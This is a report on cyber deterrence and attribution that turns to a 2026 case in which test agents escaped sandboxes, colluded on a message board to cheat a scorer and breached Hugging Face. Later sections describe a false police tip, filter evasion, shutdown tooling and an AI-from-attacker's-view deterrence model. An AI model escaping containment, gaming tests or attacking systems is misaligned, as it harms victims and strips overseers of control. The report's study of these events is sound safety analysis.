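- It can blame the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense at first blamed Iraq for break-ins to its computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
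- It can see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but the hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate one.

When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and everyone else less, so the others can attack more safely. This is why the GRU's false clues at the 2018 Winter Olympics pointed to North Korea, which was already a plausible suspect. China's reputation for hacking can protect other attackers in the same way. In the early 2000s, hackers stole American army helicopter specifications and flight-planning software in a series of break-ins called Titan Rain, which investigators traced to Chinese internet addresses. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of retaliation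 to doubts about who was responsible.

Better information can make matters worse. In one of the model's examples, Iran faces possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia and must be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first, it fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks but is sure enough about the rest to retaliate, and any attack that appears to be Saudi is Saudi.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. This leaves Iran too unsure to punish Saudi Arabia, which starts attacking whenever it can. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so the extra attacks also make Iran less sure about Israel. Its confidence that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli eventually falls from about 76% to 67%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack at every opportunity.

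In another example, with only one possible attacker, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. If it finds the code after an attack, it can retaliate, certain that North Korea was responsible. But if an attack seems to come from North Korea and the code is missing, officials have more reason to suspect a false alarm and are less willing to retaliate. With the paper's numbers, the discovery raises the chance that North Korea attacks from 25% to 33%.

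Some improvements backfire, but reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, if the defender correctly identifies who launched the additional ones. The defender also benefits from committing to a policy in advance, because it may be unwilling to retaliate after an attack. Compared with deciding afterward, the best policy is harsher when the evidence is strong but can be milder when it is weak. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise governments to act firmly when they have good information and accept that they cannot deter every attack.

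They also find that, in their model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always improves deterrence, but giving it a weaker one can undermine deterrence if the defender uses it instead of something harsher. Indictments could undermine deterrence in this way, but there is little sign that the United States would have responded more harshly to NotPetya if it had been unable to bring charges.

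These results assume that the attackers have a fairly good idea of how well the defender can attribute attacks, that the defender wants to retaliate if it knows who is guilty, and that retaliation always hurts. Baliga and colleagues leave out the older problem of whether a threat to retaliate is believable.

The last two assumptions fit North Korea poorly. American officials have repeatedly blamed it for attacks and thefts, but this has done little to create the will or the means to punish it. Part of the reason, according to the paper, is that North Korea has no vulnerable technology industry for a cyberattack to disrupt. Uncertainty about the attacker's identity matters most when the victims could do the attacker serious harm if they knew who it was.

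### When the attacker wants retaliation

For some attackers, retaliation may be a goal rather than a cost. Kydd and Walter describe provocation as an attempt to goad a government into harming civilians in the group's home territory. Most of those civilians are usually less hostile to the government than the group is. If soldiers kill their relatives or wreck their towns, these civilians may conclude that the group was right about the government and start supporting the group.

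Retaliation that harms bystanders helps the attackers only if people learn something about the government from it. A government that could have targeted only the attackers but punished everyone shows how little it cares about the rest. Spain's repression of the Basques, for example, turned many of them against the government even when they did not approve of attacks by the separatist group ETA.

We can add this to the simple model. If the response itself is worth B to the attacker, the attack pays when

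G + a × w × B > a × w × r × (1 − s) × V

With the values in the first row of the table, B would have to be more than about 78, meaning the new support would have to be worth over three-quarters of everything the attacker had. If r is only 0.1, the attacker gains more than it loses even without new support. Provocation therefore works best against an enemy that is eager to hit back but has trouble hitting the group itself.

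Kydd and Walter argue that provocation also requires a target capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people whose support the group wants, while one that never punishes indiscriminately will not overreact as the group hopes. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, which describes Baliga's research on extremists, adds that provocation backfires if the leader it is meant to influence is too dovish to respond.

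Attacks can provoke governments into overreacting partly because voters want to see action, and they can see an air strike but not an informant inside a terrorist cell or intelligence passed between allies. Blankenship (2018), in *When Do States Take the Bait*, argues that states with limited bureaucratic capacity are more likely to respond with repression. A large military response can still be the right choice even if it radicalises some people, because it might destroy the group or deter others. The best defence against provocation is to hit the attackers precisely, but this requires good intelligence.

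In 2006 Kydd and Walter thought al-Qaeda's provocation of the United States appeared to be working. They cited surveys showing falling trust in America and a report that al-Qaeda was finding it easier to recruit and raise money. But both findings concerned the invasion of Iraq, which al-Qaeda's leaders had not anticipated and which mainly helped the wider movement.

They also think September 11 was probably meant both to provoke the Americans and to wear them down until they left. The first aim requires the Americans to send troops, and the second requires them to go home. Bin Laden may have hoped to benefit either way, but if both reactions count as success, the theory is very hard to disprove. More broadly, Carter (2015), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, noted that scholars did not know when violent groups try to provoke a forceful response and when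 they try to avoid one, and that existing theory was consistent with both.

### When the attacker expects to weaken

A party that is losing power may have reason to fight now, even if fighting will harm it. Fearon's explanation is that a rising rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The rival would gladly make that promise to avoid a war, but the weakening party knows that nothing will hold the rival to it once the rival is strong.

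In a simple example, two sides divide something worth 1 a year. Each values a benefit at 0.9 of what the same benefit would be worth a year earlier, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and the weakening side loses 2 from the fighting itself. Its rival has a 30% chance of winning a war this year but will have a 70% chance from next year.

If the weakening side fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning 10, so after subtracting the losses from war it can expect 5. If it waits, it can at best keep the whole benefit this year, which is worth 1. From next year its rival will be strong enough to demand 90% of the benefit. The remaining 10% is worth 0.9 over all later years, so waiting is worth at most 1.9 and the weakening side attacks.

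A slower decline changes the answer. If the rival's chance of winning will rise only to 35%, it can demand 55%, and waiting is worth as much as 5.05. That is slightly better than war. The general condition for an attack is

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, c is the weakening side's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year's benefits, 0.9 in this example.

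The weakening side fights because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future attack. This can happen when the two sides understand each other perfectly, so better communication would not solve the problem. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains wars over first-strike advantages and over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory.

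Germany in 1914 is a partial example. Its leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise would last. Fearon concludes that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it on its own, because they still hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down.

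His model treats each side as a single rational actor and assumes that nobody can enforce an agreement and that winning a war settles the dispute for good. The last assumption fits weak attackers badly. An attacker that is about to lose everything has little to fear from retaliation, because its s is high, but it gains nothing by striking unless the attack might save it.

Suppose s is 0.9, V is 100, and an attack has a 10% chance of saving a stake that the attacker would otherwise have lost. This adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 to the attack's gain, almost as much as the G of 10 in the earlier examples. A desperate group might take that chance, as Aum apparently did, without success.

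A rising party can sometimes remove the reason to attack it by limiting or sharing its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains, so they had less reason to start a war before the balance shifted further.

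## What happened after AI agents attacked real systems in 2026?

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations while developers were training or testing the agents. The harshest measures were against individual models. In the best-documented case, an attack on the company Hugging Face, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, locked away the prototype that did most of the hacking. But six weeks after admitting the attack, OpenAI released a new flagship model. It now faces a federal investigation and a lawsuit from California, while President Trump has refused to slow AI development.

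### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was a prototype that only a few employees used, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to contain them.

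According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents running on the two models escaped the sandbox and reached the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they took control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher's summary of their findings (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

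Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had powered the agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

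On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its own investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' role on July 21.

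Attribution took a week from the end of the attack, compared with seven months or more for WannaCry and NotPetya. It was quick largely because the agents' developer had records of their actions and came forward. Hugging Face might have taken much longer to identify the source on its own.

OpenAI could also have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected agents probing the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded an internal service, which became unavailable on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests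 on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

The damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but nothing suggests losses close to NotPetya's.

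### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. California alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

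Nobody outside the companies knows the full number of incidents. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Many may have been minor, and IBTimes UK stresses that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. But by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

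### What happened to the models

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models by July 23, ten days after the attack ended. On July 29 it found and shut down another version it had missed. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. It moved the saved copies into restricted storage, removed them from their original locations and began to change their encryption keys.

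This outcome is close to the prediction in the argument against attacking. People identified the AI, were willing to stop it and had access to every system it ran on. Related models also faced consequences. However, OpenAI kept the copies, and its rules allow it to bring models back for particular tasks under tighter restrictions.

The prototype may have had little to lose. OpenAI had never intended to release it, and developers routinely replace research prototypes with newer ones. In the simple model, *s* was probably high, because the prototype would soon have fallen out of use even if its agents had behaved perfectly.

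The consequences were much milder for GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity, according to Greenblatt. OpenAI continued to sell it on the grounds that the commercial version had safeguards that the test version lacked. The consequences were also mild for a third model, whose agents used keys and code left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access inside OpenAI on July 19. The model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, although OpenAI stressed that the two had different final training.

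OpenAI released Astra on September 3. VentureBeat's *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen 2026) reported the company's view that Astra probably marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The contrast with the prototype might mean that OpenAI protects models that earn money, or that it punished the prototype for doing most of the damage. Both explanations fit, because nobody was paying for the prototype.

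OpenAI also restricted models that had not taken part in the attack. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

A second pause followed in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a Reuters story, dates this to September 2. Other reports give September 20, which fits better with OpenAI's account of an 11-day pause that ended on October 1.

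OpenAI spent part of that pause directing teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. It said the agents had not found an easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. In October METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

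In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unhappy with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it told users what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra had not attacked anyone. Before the summer's incidents, OpenAI might have released it anyway, but there is no way to check.

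Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI rates its cyber risk as "critical", the same as GPT-6 Astra's. It is also OpenAI's first publicly released model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of other AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Because of these ratings, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

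By mid-November, OpenAI had ended both pauses and replaced the model it had cancelled. Apart from the prototype's confinement, the main announced restriction still in force was the ban on internet access during advanced training. The ban matters because agents with internet access caused most of the trouble, but it does not limit how capable the next model can be.

### What happened to the companies

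The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. About two weeks later, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Engadget reported that the agency also wanted some of the two companies' marketing materials and planned to question senior executives.

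Marketing materials matter because the FTC is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. A case could depend on whether the companies misled their customers about safety, even if the hacking harmed no customers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack.

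California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16. The lawsuit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

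CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Bonta dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He blames OpenAI's culture, which he says puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

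The fines might be tiny. California is asking for $2,500 from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the defendants would owe $400,000 in total. But the total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by counting each misleading statement.

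The other remedies are more threatening to OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender any profits it made from them. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests every future model. But the company released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after he filed the lawsuit, so the case had no visible effect on its immediate plans.

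Eight states have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and other users, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Those lawsuits are not a response to the attacks.

Hugging Face, the main victim, was conciliatory. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. The company later joined an OpenAI programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence. Victims of al-Qaeda or the GRU had no comparable reason to work with their attackers. Delangue could treat the agents as the attackers and OpenAI as a business that had made a serious mistake.

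OpenAI's finances are mixed evidence of a wider backlash. Reuters reported in September that the company was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027, according to Bloomberg. If investors did lower their valuation because of the attacks, the reduction was small compared with the gain since March.

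The attack may even have impressed some investors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that OpenAI has long described its models as dangerous, and that investors take this to mean the models are powerful. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story published two days after OpenAI's admission, reported his comments. If he is right, news of the attack might have hurt OpenAI less than news of an ordinary security failure would have, even if OpenAI did not want the attack.

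### Did people turn against AI?

Many people treated the attack as a reason to restrain AI in general. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the Associated Press that the attack was a warning shot and that people should stop making AI smarter, which would probably require global cooperation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was among those who renewed calls for regulation. OpenAI called the episode "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world", according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*.

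Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. According to Engadget, AI executives and employees made several calls for governments to intervene, particularly in the development of the most advanced models. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and agreed that the industry had to pace itself. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

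CBS News cites a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. One poll can't show whether the incidents changed these opinions, because many Americans could have held them already.

Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown, arguing that AI is vital to the national interest. On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and talk to the industry, consumers and others affected by it. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, he had signed an executive order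 that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

The companies that had endorsed a slower pace continued to compete. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it advertised that the model outperformed Anthropic's most powerful one on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic was about to go public. This continued competition suggests that neither company was willing to fall behind the other while they worked out what a slower pace would mean. It did not break Amodei's or Altman's promises, because Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and coordination do not require companies to stop releasing models.

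The attack led to investigations and changed what many people in the industry were willing to say, but governments did not ban a class of models or impose a general limit on their development. This response was much weaker than the backlash that the argument against attacking depends on.

### What makes a warning shot work

Some AI governance researchers have proposed eight criteria for judging whether an AI incident will lead people to take effective action against the danger of superintelligence. They think incidents often fail to prompt such action, and they want governments to act without waiting for one. They applied most of their criteria to pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not to AI systems that escape human control, which they left for later research. The verdicts in the last column below are therefore this report's rough judgement, not the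 researchers', and are based on events up to mid-November.

| Criterion | What it requires | The incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | Met |
| Timely | People still have time to prevent something worse | Probably met |
| Visceral | The harm makes a strong impression | Mostly not met |
| Sudden | The harm comes fast enough to create a shared moment | Partly met |
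| Unexpected | The event surprises people enough to change their beliefs | Partly met |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Met |
| Backlash | People become hostile to further AI development | Partly met |
| Response availability | A workable policy has well-placed supporters | Partly met |

The incidents' weakest point as a cause of backlash was that few people felt any harm directly. Most people had never used Hugging Face and would not have noticed the attack without reading about it. The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 did less to demonstrate a new kind of danger, but drivers who queued for petrol felt its effects themselves. Technical sophistication does little to make up for a lack of such harm. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was more advanced than the one on Colonial, but few people outside the security industry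 remember it.

OpenAI's admission caused brief alarm in July. After that, news of further incidents came every few weeks, often with little detail about the harm. People can get used to a danger that grows this way. There might have been a scandal if the public had learned on the same day about all of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI contacted.

Delangue called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", and OpenAI also described it as unprecedented. But sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack things and had switched off some of their safeguards, so it should not have been so surprised. Someone who accepts that explanation has little reason to worry more about AI than before.

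AI's role was unusually clear because the developer identified its own models. By contrast, an investigator who suspected that someone had made a virus with an AI's help might never be able to prove it. People who agree that AI was involved can still disagree about what to blame. Bonta blames OpenAI's culture, and he is suing to have a judge make OpenAI safer. That could be the right remedy if better management would have prevented the attack, which is plausible because OpenAI missed warnings. But that remedy would do little about a danger that comes from increasingly capable models, regardless of who trains them.

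The timing was favourable, because the developers could still shut down the models involved. Policies were also ready. Amodei had a plan, OpenAI itself was calling for mandatory national regulation, and several legislators wanted to act. But a policy needs support from people who can adopt it as well as from people who understand the problem, and Trump, who was best placed to impose one, chose a voluntary policy.

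### When the answer is more AI

An attack can make people want more AI, because AI can also help defend against attacks. The researchers behind the criteria think a backlash against AI-assisted hacking would most likely end this way. They cite Anthropic, which argued after hackers used Claude in a 2025 campaign that the abilities that made Claude useful for hacking also made it crucial for defence.

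Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyse the attack, but the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the company instead used its own machines to run GLM 5.2, a model that the Chinese firm Z.ai had released for anyone to download. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. A victim of an AI attack therefore had a practical reason to want an AI with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face later became a closer customer of OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it, by joining OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders.

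OpenAI drew a similar lesson, warning in its technical report that criminals would soon use groups of agents like these and recommending that organisations use more AI for defence. After the attack, it used its own models to look for weaknesses, and in September it used agents to test the repairs. On November 13, according to AND Magazine, the FBI warned that hackers were using an AI tool to automate intrusions. The warning gives companies another reason to buy AI for defence.

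More AI defence and tighter limits on AI are compatible. OpenAI expanded its use of defensive agents and also cut off internet access during training. Defensive AI is probably useful, because agents can look for flaws much faster than people can. The danger for anyone who wants to restrain AI is that money and attention go to defence instead, while developers keep building more powerful models. This would also weaken the argument that an attack by one AI would hurt the prospects of other AIs, since victims might hire those other AIs to protect them.

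This effect has a limit. If attacks kept disrupting hospitals or power supplies despite better defences, people might stop believing that more AI was the solution. The attacks in 2026 did not cause such sustained disruption.

### What accidents during tests can reveal

These incidents are good evidence about a fairly easy case, in which the developer wants to cooperate and still controls the computers running the model. Even then, OpenAI at first missed one version of the prototype, so a cooperative developer can lose track of what it is running. The incidents are much weaker evidence about escaped copies, because no one had to find the prototype on computers outside the company's control before shutting it down.

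The incidents are also weak evidence of how people would react to a deliberate and deadly attack, because they were mostly accidents in which agents pursued a narrow task by unacceptable means. Delangue could forgive OpenAI, and Trump could refuse to slow AI down, without much political damage. Both would face very different pressures after an attack that killed many people.

The American response to the bombing of the USS Cole similarly misled bin Laden about what would follow September 11. Observers who conclude from 2026 that people will tolerate AI attacks could be making the same mistake. The record supports only the claim that attacks causing modest damage and no deaths have not been enough to provoke a general crackdown.

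The test conditions make it harder to judge how dangerous the models are. The agents had fewer safeguards than commercial models and a task that called for hacking, so the public versions would probably be less likely to behave this way. But the agents got as far as they did without any known plan to seize power or survive. Capable agents that had prepared an attack would have chosen when to act and might have done more to avoid detection.

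The independent investigators, METR and Redwood, could not determine how far these agents would have gone. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning, but almost all covered only July 7 to July 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the security failures, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs from the investigation. METR wants future investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether training taught it to misbehave, according to The Decoder. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

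The known incidents are also an incomplete sample. Hugging Face noticed its attackers and OpenAI's agents set off alarms, but other intrusions may have gone undetected. Companies also choose which of their own incidents to publish, unless a subpoena forces them to disclose more. An AI that attacked deliberately would have more reason to hide than agents trying to pass a test, so if such an attack has happened, it is among the least likely to appear in the record.

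## Could people identify and shut down an AI that had attacked?

People could probably stop an attacking AI within a minute of deciding to, if it was still running on its developer's computers. Deciding would take longer, because they would first have to notice the attack and work out that an AI was behind it. An escaped copy would be much harder to stop, because they would have to find every computer it was running on, perhaps including some in countries that refused to help. Drastic measures might make that search unnecessary, but they would do enormous harm and might not work.

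### Who, or what, attacked?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise that began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. One group was all officials, while another had only one.

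The players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players still had to recommend a response.

Their recommendations depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

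In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Players in all four runs now thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital.

The designers chose the one-week delay, so it is not evidence of how quickly real investigators could identify an AI. The exercise also lasted only two hours and required no preparation, and real officials might behave differently after 26 deaths. But the exercise illustrates how blaming the wrong attacker could be worse than blaming no one. If the United States had mobilised against China during that week, it would have antagonised the country whose help it was about to need, and the AI would have kept spreading.

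Waiting for better evidence would not have been easy either. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures. But they identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Human hackers use AI too, so to blame an AI for an attack, investigators have to show both that an AI did the hacking and that nobody told it to. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, makes this distinction. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, as the Trump administration does, and defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the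 limits their operator set.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* excludes from this definition an agent that an outsider has tricked with malicious instructions, and a model whose behaviour was caused by a hidden flaw that someone deliberately built into it. A victim who sees only the intruder's traffic may be unable to tell these cases apart. The developer's records can show which case occurred, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, but an escaped copy would not leave its records with the developer. RAND's players noted that the US government would depend on private companies, which own the affected networks and employ most of the people who understand AI models.

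Developers can be slow even when they have the records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic took 72 days to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The article's author co-founded a security company and so has an interest in stressing the danger, but these delays are much longer than the week in RAND's exercise.

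### The outages of November 2026

People can also blame AI for ordinary faults. On November 12, 2026, an outage hit Microsoft services, including Outlook. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. On November 16, customers of several large banks lost access to their accounts, and United Airlines had a system failure.

That day Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that AI might have caused the outages. He got the theory from "one guy in the tech industry", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’*. In this theory, AI repairs its own code so quickly that each change sets off others, and older systems cannot keep up. Mullin called the outages unrelated and said he was 98% certain that they were not a cyberattack.

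An old router appears to have grounded the flights, and a software fault appears to have caused the trouble at JPMorgan Chase, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). The causes of some other outages were still unclear when Mullin spoke, but none of the companies had blamed an attacker.

Mullin ruled out a cyberattack because investigators had found no suspicious traffic and nobody had claimed responsibility. The first reason is better. Investigators could learn little from the lack of a claim about whether an AI was responsible, since an AI might have nothing to gain from taking credit.

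The episode did little harm, but it shows how confused the first days of a real attack could be. Investigators would have to separate the AI's work from routine failures while officials speculated on television. Rumours of a coming blackout were already spreading in November because the government had planned a test of its emergency alert system for the 17th. If officials blamed AI for a few faults that turned out to be caused by old routers, people might be slower to believe them when an AI was responsible.

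### Stopping an AI on its developer's computers

Once people know which AI to stop, stopping it is easiest if it is still running on its developer's computers. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system for stopping models during research. OpenAI says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room works. When a researcher starts a job, such as training or testing a model, Control Room gives the job's code an identification number, which the code sends with every request for output from a model. Before the model responds, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If an engineer or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request.

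The job's code may keep running after that, but it gets nothing more from the model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. Cutting off the model is useful because researchers constantly rewrite the code for their experiments, and a mistake there could disable a stop button. OpenAI uses far fewer programs to run the models, so it is easier to make sure that a stop command works on all of them. If Control Room fails, OpenAI blocks every request until it is working again.

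The 35 seconds is a maximum, and it excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Those steps were the slow part in September, when an agent in training got around OpenAI's network filters to question an outside chatbot. Staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*.

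OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If they had followed this rule and used Control Room, they could have stopped the September run after about 46 minutes. In the most serious cases, OpenAI also lets a monitoring model stop a job without waiting for a person.

OpenAI's staff discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after it had ended, so a faster off switch would have made little difference. Control Room would have helped only if someone had understood what the agents were doing.

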